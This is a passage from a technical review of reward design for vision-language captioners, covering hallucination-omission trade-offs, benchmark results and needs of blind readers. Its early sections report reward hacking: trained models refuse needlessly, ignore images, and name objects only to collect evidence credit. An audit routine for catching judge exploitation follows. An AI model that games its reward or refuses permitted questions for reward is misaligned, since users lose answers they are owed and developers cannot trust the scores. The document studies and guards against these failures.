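Leaving aside questions labeled ambiguous, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering under the outcome-only reward whenever a question has more than a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. All three rewards also subtract 0.01 points per word, which lowers this threshold to about 18% when the model chooses between a 150-word answer and a ten-word refusal. A length penalty meant only to discourage rambling can therefore also encourage excessive caution.

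A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, evaluated the results. The study uses four measures:

- The reward hacking rate is the share of outputs that the evaluator labels as hacking, for example because they refuse needlessly or ignore the image.
- The newly rewarded failure rate is the same share among outputs that earned more reward than the starting model's output.
- The reward-oracle gap is the average change in the evaluator's score, on a scale from 0 to 10.
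- The worse rate is the share of outputs whose score fell.

These are the reward hacking rates on questions with clear labels:

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models and models trained with the answer-aware reward hacked less, but they still hacked. With the outcome-only reward, 54.9% of the largest model's outputs scored worse than before reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, the same model's average score rose by 0.22 points, but 26.4% of its outputs still got worse. The average score for captions could likewise improve while a similar minority of them gets worse.

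Adding visual evidence made hacking slightly more common at all four sizes, although any one of these increases could be chance with only 320 test questions. A model can earn the evidence credit by naming objects without using them in its answer. A caption reward that gave credit for every listed object word would encourage the same behavior.

The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5% when a vision-language model, rather than a word list, checked the evidence. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable. That seems plausible, but the comparison also replaced safety questions with questions about charts. The vision-language model was also the study's evaluator, which may have made the improvement look larger.

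Ambiguous questions increased hacking further. For the smallest model, the hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1% with the outcome-only reward, and from 27.7% to 36.7% with the evidence-aware one. The comparable cases in captioning are blurred, distant or partly hidden objects, which a judge is most likely to get wrong.

The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall hacking rate for the smallest and largest models under both the outcome-only and answer-aware rewards. Yao and colleagues take this as proof that training creates new failures. The measure doesn't check whether the starting model's output had already failed, so it shows more directly that reward gains went disproportionately to failures than that training created new ones.

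The training algorithm also mattered in a stress test that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence. GRPO's hacking rate was between 48% and 53%. RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, reached 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% with the smallest model to 45.5% with the 8-billion-parameter one. Yao and colleagues think that GRPO's division weakens extreme rewards. If so, removing it may let a captioner learn a shortcut faster. Because the test's reward was so crude, the results are only weak evidence about ordinary caption training.

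### An audit routine

No single log covers all of these shortcuts, but a developer can check for most of them cheaply:

1. Alongside caption length, log hedges per 100 words, the number of claims or differences per caption, and the share of claims that repeat another. If the number of claims rises but matches with the reference don't, the captioner may be padding or splitting.
2. Every 25 to 50 steps, have a second judge, from a different developer and with no role in training, make the separate error counts on a fixed set of images. If the training judge reports progress and the second judge doesn't, the captioner is probably exploiting the first.
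3. Reword a few dozen captions without changing their content, by joining or splitting sentences, and score them again. A large change in reward means that the captioner can gain from phrasing alone.
4. Have people compare captions with the images and look for errors that neither judge listed. Draw half the sample at random and half from the captions whose reward rose most since the start of training. More failures in the second half suggest that the reward favors them. With 100 captions in each half and a failure rate near 20%, each estimate has a margin of about 8 points, so only a large gap is informative.
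5. Save checkpoints and stop when the second judge's counts no longer improve, even if the reward is still rising.

Reward hacking could explain why the captioners in *ClaimDiff-RL* got worse after step 200, but the paper doesn't specify which measures fell. Repeated images can't explain a decline that began soon after that step, because training had used only 6,400 of the 10,000 images by then, at 32 per step. A developer who picks the best of several checkpoints should report that checkpoint's results on new images, since its lead may be partly due to chance.

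## Choosing a balance between invention and omission

Even a captioner that exploits no loophole has to settle somewhere between inventing details and leaving them out, and its developer has to decide where. The decision needs a price, k, which is the number of hallucinations that do as much harm as one missing fact. If k is 2, leaving out the menu board is as bad as inventing both a dog and a bicycle. The cost of a captioner's errors, measured in hallucinations, is then:

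cost = hallucinations per image + k × missing facts per image

Anyone who calls one captioner better balanced than another assumes a value of k, unless the first captioner both invents fewer details and omits fewer facts.

### Three settings and their prices

*ClaimDiff-RL* includes an experiment that shows this trade-off. Before adding the penalty for hedging, its developers trained captioners on the relative reward with three sets of severity weights, listed here in the order style errors, omissions and false claims. The last three columns are not in the paper and come from applying the cost formula to its error counts.

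| Weights | Hallucinations per image | Missing facts per image | Cost if k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | 2.18 | 0.49 | 2.67 | 3.16 | 3.65 |
| Default (1, 1.25, 1.6) | 1.60 | 0.76 | 2.36 | 3.12 | 3.88 |
| Stronger (1, 1.5, 2) | 1.32 | 0.92 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Moving from the default to the stronger weights avoids 0.28 hallucinations and adds 0.16 missing facts, so it is better if k, the harm of a missing fact relative to a hallucination, is below 0.28/0.16 = 1.75. Moving from equal weights to the default avoids 0.58 hallucinations and adds 0.27 missing facts, so it is better if k is below about 2.15. The stronger weights are therefore best when k is below 1.75, the default when k is between 1.75 and about 2.15, and equal weights when k is higher.

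So the developers' default is the best of the three only if an omission is about twice as bad as an invention. But their judge prompt ranks false claims as the most severe error, and the default weights count an omission as 1.25/1.6 ≈ 0.78 of a false claim. At k = 0.78, the weighted error would be 2.04 with the stronger weights and 2.19 with the default.

Equal weights train the captioner as if k were 1, yet at k = 1 its errors do the most total harm of the three captioners. This can happen because the weights in a reward don't determine how much harm the errors in the finished captions do. Under equal weights, guessing at a fact in the reference never scores worse than leaving it out, and the judge may also overlook some errors more often than others. A developer should therefore adjust the weights until the measured errors reach an acceptable balance.

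The developers also chose the default setting because it did best on MEDC, the measure from the hedging experiment that subtracts the errors in Gemini's caption from those in the captioner's. The default scored 0.52, the stronger weights 0.86 and equal weights 0.92, where lower is better. This result differs from the comparison at k = 1, where the stronger weights win, even though MEDC also gives every error the same weight. The difference may arise because MEDC also counts style errors, and because it improves when a caption mentions something that Gemini's caption left out.

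### How much the experiment can settle

Even at k = 2, the value most favorable to the default, its penalty is only 0.04 lower than that of either alternative (3.12 versus 3.16). The margin of error for this difference is about ±0.4, based on the earlier estimates of sampling error and assuming a moderate correlation between captioners on the same images. The data therefore can't show that the default is the best choice at any value of k.

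The difference between equal and stronger weights is much clearer. The stronger weights gave 0.86 fewer hallucinations (about ±0.24) and 0.43 more missing facts (about ±0.16). The two settings are equally good if one missing fact counts as much as two hallucinations, but given those margins, the break-even ratio could be from about 1.3 to 3.4. The paper reports one result per setting, so variation between training runs would widen this range.

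For facts that the reference mentions, the three sets of weights imply guessing thresholds of 0, 0.22 and 0.25. Moving from the second set to the third should therefore have changed the captions far less than moving from the first to the second. It still changed both error counts by about half as much, which is another hint of noise.

A developer who thinks an omission is no worse than an invention can choose the stronger weights with some confidence, and one who thinks an omission is four times as bad can choose equal weights. If an omission is about twice as bad, the three settings are practically tied.

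### The relative and actor-only rewards

The form of the reward also affects the balance. In *ClaimDiff-RL*'s training curves, the relative reward kept missing facts low, while the actor-only reward steadily reduced hallucinations without a large rise in missing facts. The paper doesn't tabulate these counts for the actor-only captioner, so its break-even price is unknown. It does give F1 scores on CAPability:

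| Element | Before reinforcement learning | Relative | Actor-only | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object category | 81.2 | 82.8 | 79.5 | 83.3 |
| Number of objects | 44.1 | 49.8 | 45.6 | 48.5 |
| Color | 71.0 | 71.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Spatial relation | 57.9 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| Scene | 79.0 | 81.1 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| Camera angle | 63.8 | 67.0 | 65.5 | 76.6 |
| Written text | 95.4 | 95.4 | 93.0 | 96.8 |
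| Style | 88.6 | 88.1 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| Character identity | 44.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 69.2 |
| Average | 69.5 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 75.7 |

The relative reward raised the average by 2 points, and the actor-only reward barely changed it. Both did better than the holistic rewards, which lowered it. The captioner trained on the relative reward beat Gemini, its teacher and judge, on counting, spatial relations and scenes. Almost all of Gemini's remaining lead comes from camera angle and character identity. Recognizing a character takes knowledge that a captioner may lack, and a reward can't teach it unless some rollout contains the right name.

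These gains don't prove that the captioner became more accurate. F1 favors guessing, so a captioner that states numbers more often can score higher on counting even if no larger share of them is correct. This plausibly explains part of the rise, since the relative reward is the one that encourages extra detail.

The developers also tested whether the captioners could still answer questions about images. The table gives the average over five benchmarks and the score on HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution images and showed the largest swings:

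| Captioner | Average | HRBench-4K |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 66.9 | 74.5 |
| After fine-tuning on Gemini's captions | 58.2 | 53.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then relative reward | 63.5 | 66.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then actor-only reward | 60.7 | 62.0 |
| Actor-only reward without fine-tuning | 67.5 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on captions did far more damage than any reward. The relative reward recovered about 60% of the loss. The actor-only reward recovered less than the holistic reward with a reference (61.3), so some of the recovery seems to come from reinforcement learning in general. The captioner that skipped fine-tuning avoided the loss entirely but hallucinated more than the fine-tuned one trained on the same reward. Someone who needs a model for both captions and questions may reasonably accept the extra hallucination, but someone who only wants captions probably wouldn't.

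### BalCapRL against CapRL and RubiCap

Ye and colleagues compared BalCapRL with the released CapRL and RubiCap captioners, all of which started from Qwen2.5-VL models:

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| CapRL | 48.6 | 82.6 | −50.6 | 403 |
| RubiCap | 43.0 | 71.1 | −29.5 | 149 |
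| BalCapRL | 50.8 | 75.0 | −3.8 | 175 |
| **7 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Before training | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 136 |
| RubiCap | 50.5 | 76.0 | 22.7 | 176 |
| BalCapRL | 53.4 | 79.1 | 28.5 | 192 |

BalCapRL beat RubiCap on every benchmark at both sizes. Whether it beat CapRL depends on how the captions are used. A text-only model answered many more questions from CapRL's captions, but BalCapRL's captions did far better in direct comparisons and were less than half as long. BalCapRL also had the higher DCScore, which can't be due to length because its captions were shorter. But its reward resembles DCScore in using precision and recall over claims, which gives it an advantage on that metric.

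On LLaVA-1.5-7B, BalCapRL reached a DCScore of 36.6, slightly above FeedQuill's 34.5. It also preserved the 3-billion-parameter model's other abilities, with an average score on ten general vision benchmarks of 72.6 before training and 72.7 after. The average was 72.3 for CapRL, 70.7 for RubiCap, and 69.8 for a model fine-tuned to imitate the same reference captions.

One of the paper's examples illustrates what the scores mean. The photograph shows a carved pumpkin that, according to a human description, has one triangular eye and a big open mouth with a single tooth. CapRL's caption mentions the open mouth, but also a paper hat and a label with the number 4, neither of which is in the human description. BalCapRL's caption is much shorter, never mentions the mouth, and adds a small round eye. RubiCap's caption gets the mouth right. One image proves little, but here even the captioner with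 the best scores for its size makes both kinds of error.

The variants that Ye and colleagues trained with one term removed show where the choice lies. Dropping the language term was a trade, with better scores for content but many more lost comparisons, and a developer who only needs training data might take it. Dropping precision was simply a loss, since DCScore fell and neither of the other scores improved. Varying the weight on precision, with the other two weights fixed at 0.3, gives a similar picture:

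| Weight on precision | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCScore | 41.2 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| CaptionQA | 73.6 | 75.0 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 |
| CapArena | −13.8 | −3.8 | −5.8 | −12.0 | −10.0 |

A small weight on precision improved all three scores, and the exact size of the nonzero weight mattered little. The CapArena differences between the nonzero weights may well be noise, because what appears to be the same configuration scores −12.0 in one of the paper's tables and −19.0 in another.

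### Trading errors and reducing both

A new reward can reduce one kind of captioning error while increasing the other, or it can reduce both. Reducing both is better however the two errors are weighted, so preferring it doesn't require knowing k.

With the severity weights, each reduction in hallucinations came with more missing facts. The holistic rewards in *ClaimDiff-RL* showed the same trade-off. SARGO reduced both errors, as its captions had a lower share of absent objects and covered more of the real ones. The evidence on CuRe is mixed. Its captioner gave fewer wrong answers and left fewer questions unanswered on VCapsBench, but lost recall on DREAM-1K.

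The published scores for BalCapRL and the CAPability results aren't enough to settle the question, because DCScore and F1 both combine precision with recall and can rise while one of the two falls. Ye and colleagues propose a summary measure, b-CapScore, which is the harmonic mean of precision, recall and language quality. It ranks captioners much as people do, with a rank correlation of 0.956, compared with 0.943 for DCScore. But it is also a single number, so readers can't see how it trades precision against recall. Publishing precision and recall next to it would let readers weigh the two themselves.

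### Captions for training image and video generators

For captions that will train a generator, developers can measure the price directly by training generators on captions with known errors. Cheng, Patel and Yang (2024), in *Precision or Recall?*, did this with about 8,000 images that people had described in detail. They varied coverage by adding descriptions of up to three regions of each image, and precision by having a language model alter some of the sentences. They then fine-tuned an image generator on each version and scored how well its pictures matched new prompts:

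| Sentences left unaltered | No added regions | Three added regions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.238 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.283 | 0.324 |
| 100% | 0.320 | 0.347 |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that precision matters more than coverage. Correct captions with no added regions beat altered captions with three added regions, even though the altered captions contained nearly three times as many nouns. But perfect precision doesn't justify unlimited loss of coverage. The same short, correct captions did slightly worse than long ones with errors in half their sentences, partly because an altered sentence was usually still mostly true.

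Their second experiment used captions from three vision-language models. BLIP-2's captions averaged 2.1 entities and 93% of their claims were correct, compared with 4.9 entities and 91% for LLaVA, and 6.5 entities and 83% for uform. Generators trained on LLaVA's captions did best and those trained on uform's did worst. If those percentages applied to the entities, and if benefits and harms added up, this ranking would mean that one wrong entity cancels the benefit of roughly 4 to 9 correct ones. That puts k between about 0.1 and 0.3, which would favor the stronger weights in *ClaimDiff-RL* or even stronger ones. The estimate is crude because the three models' captions differ in other ways and a LLaVA model also judged their accuracy.

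A more tightly controlled test on video generators produced a similar result. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Alphabet*, generated short clips of colored letters moving across a black background, so that they knew every fact about each clip. They trained 35 models on captions with different rates of wrong and missing attributes. The models' picture quality fell by 8.1 decibels when only 30% of the stated attributes were correct, and by 7.6 decibels when the captions mentioned only 30% of the attributes, all correctly. Wrong attributes also reduced the models' control over color, direction, size and speed more than missing ones did.

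Most of the loss from wrong attributes, 5.8 decibels, occurred as the share of correct attributes fell from 99% to 95%. Such a steep drop probably doesn't carry over to real video, since captions there are much less than 99% correct and generators trained on them still work well. The test also used random wrong values, whereas real captioners tend to repeat particular mistakes.

Omissions also caused problems. Models trained on captions that included only 30% of the attributes took at least twice as much computation to reach the same validation loss as a model trained on complete captions. When Zheng and colleagues removed color from every caption, each trained model came to favor certain colors, which varied from run to run. Removing the direction of movement did little harm, because the start and end positions still implied it. An omission therefore does the most harm when users will want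 to control the missing detail and the rest of the caption doesn't imply it.

### Descriptions for blind readers

A blind reader often can't tell that a detail is false, so counting inventions understates their danger. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used a description app built on GPT-4o for two weeks. They rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76. The initial descriptions were good, but the app answered 22.2% of follow-up questions incorrectly and declined to answer another 10.8%. Some errors were subtle and serious, such as a medication dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

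Omissions do less harm in an app that answers questions than in a fixed description on a web page, because the reader can ask for what is missing. Participants asked follow-up questions after 68% of the descriptions, often about less prominent details or to have text read out word for word. But asking only helps if the reader suspects that something is missing and the app answers correctly.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people for *It's trained by non-disabled people*. The error respondents met most often in product descriptions was missing critical information, such as a brand or an ingredient. This doesn't show that omissions do more harm than invented details. Someone holding a jar knows that it has a brand and notices when the description leaves it out, but a wrong brand sounds as convincing as the right one. Garg and colleagues cite earlier work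 in which blind participants noticed only half of an object recognizer's mistakes. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) adds that small errors are particularly hard to spot in long, otherwise correct descriptions.

Asking people which description they prefer can be a misleading way to decide how to weigh invented details against missing ones. In a small survey for *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), eight participants preferred long answers 75% more often than short ones, though they liked short ones better for questions about a single attribute, such as the color of a shirt. Experts had written the long answers and crowd workers the short ones, so the preference may reflect quality as well as length. In later interviews, blind and low-vision evaluators said that extensive detail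 made some answers seem more correct. A captioner trained on such preferences could learn to invent details.

Which facts are salient also varies. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) summarizes studies in which people wanted different details on different platforms and for different goals. Hair color, for example, mattered on dating sites. Scoring omissions against a fixed list of salient facts would be inaccurate for some of these readers, whatever the size of the penalty.

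### Finding a price for a particular use

If the captions are for human readers, a developer could show people pairs of captions with every invention and omission marked, and ask which caption they would rather have received. The errors need to be marked because unmarked inventions look like useful details. If readers will accept one invention in exchange for two additional salient facts, but not for fewer, k is about 0.5. With that k, the stronger weights in *ClaimDiff-RL* give a combined error of 1.78, compared with 1.98 for the default weights and 2.43 for equal weights.

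When captions will be used as training data, the most reliable method is to caption the same images with several captioners, train a small model on each set of captions, and compare the results. This way, nobody has to decide how much worse an invented detail is than a missing fact.

A single penalty for all false claims may be too crude. Misreading the dose on a medicine bottle is far worse than inventing a bicycle, and omitting the dose and suggesting another photo is much safer than guessing. *ClaimDiff-RL* gives both false claims the same severity, but its judge also identifies the type of each error, so a developer could give misread text a heavier weight without changing the other weights. The paper doesn't test this. A developer who tries it should count text errors separately, because the heavier weight could lead a captioner to stop reading labels.
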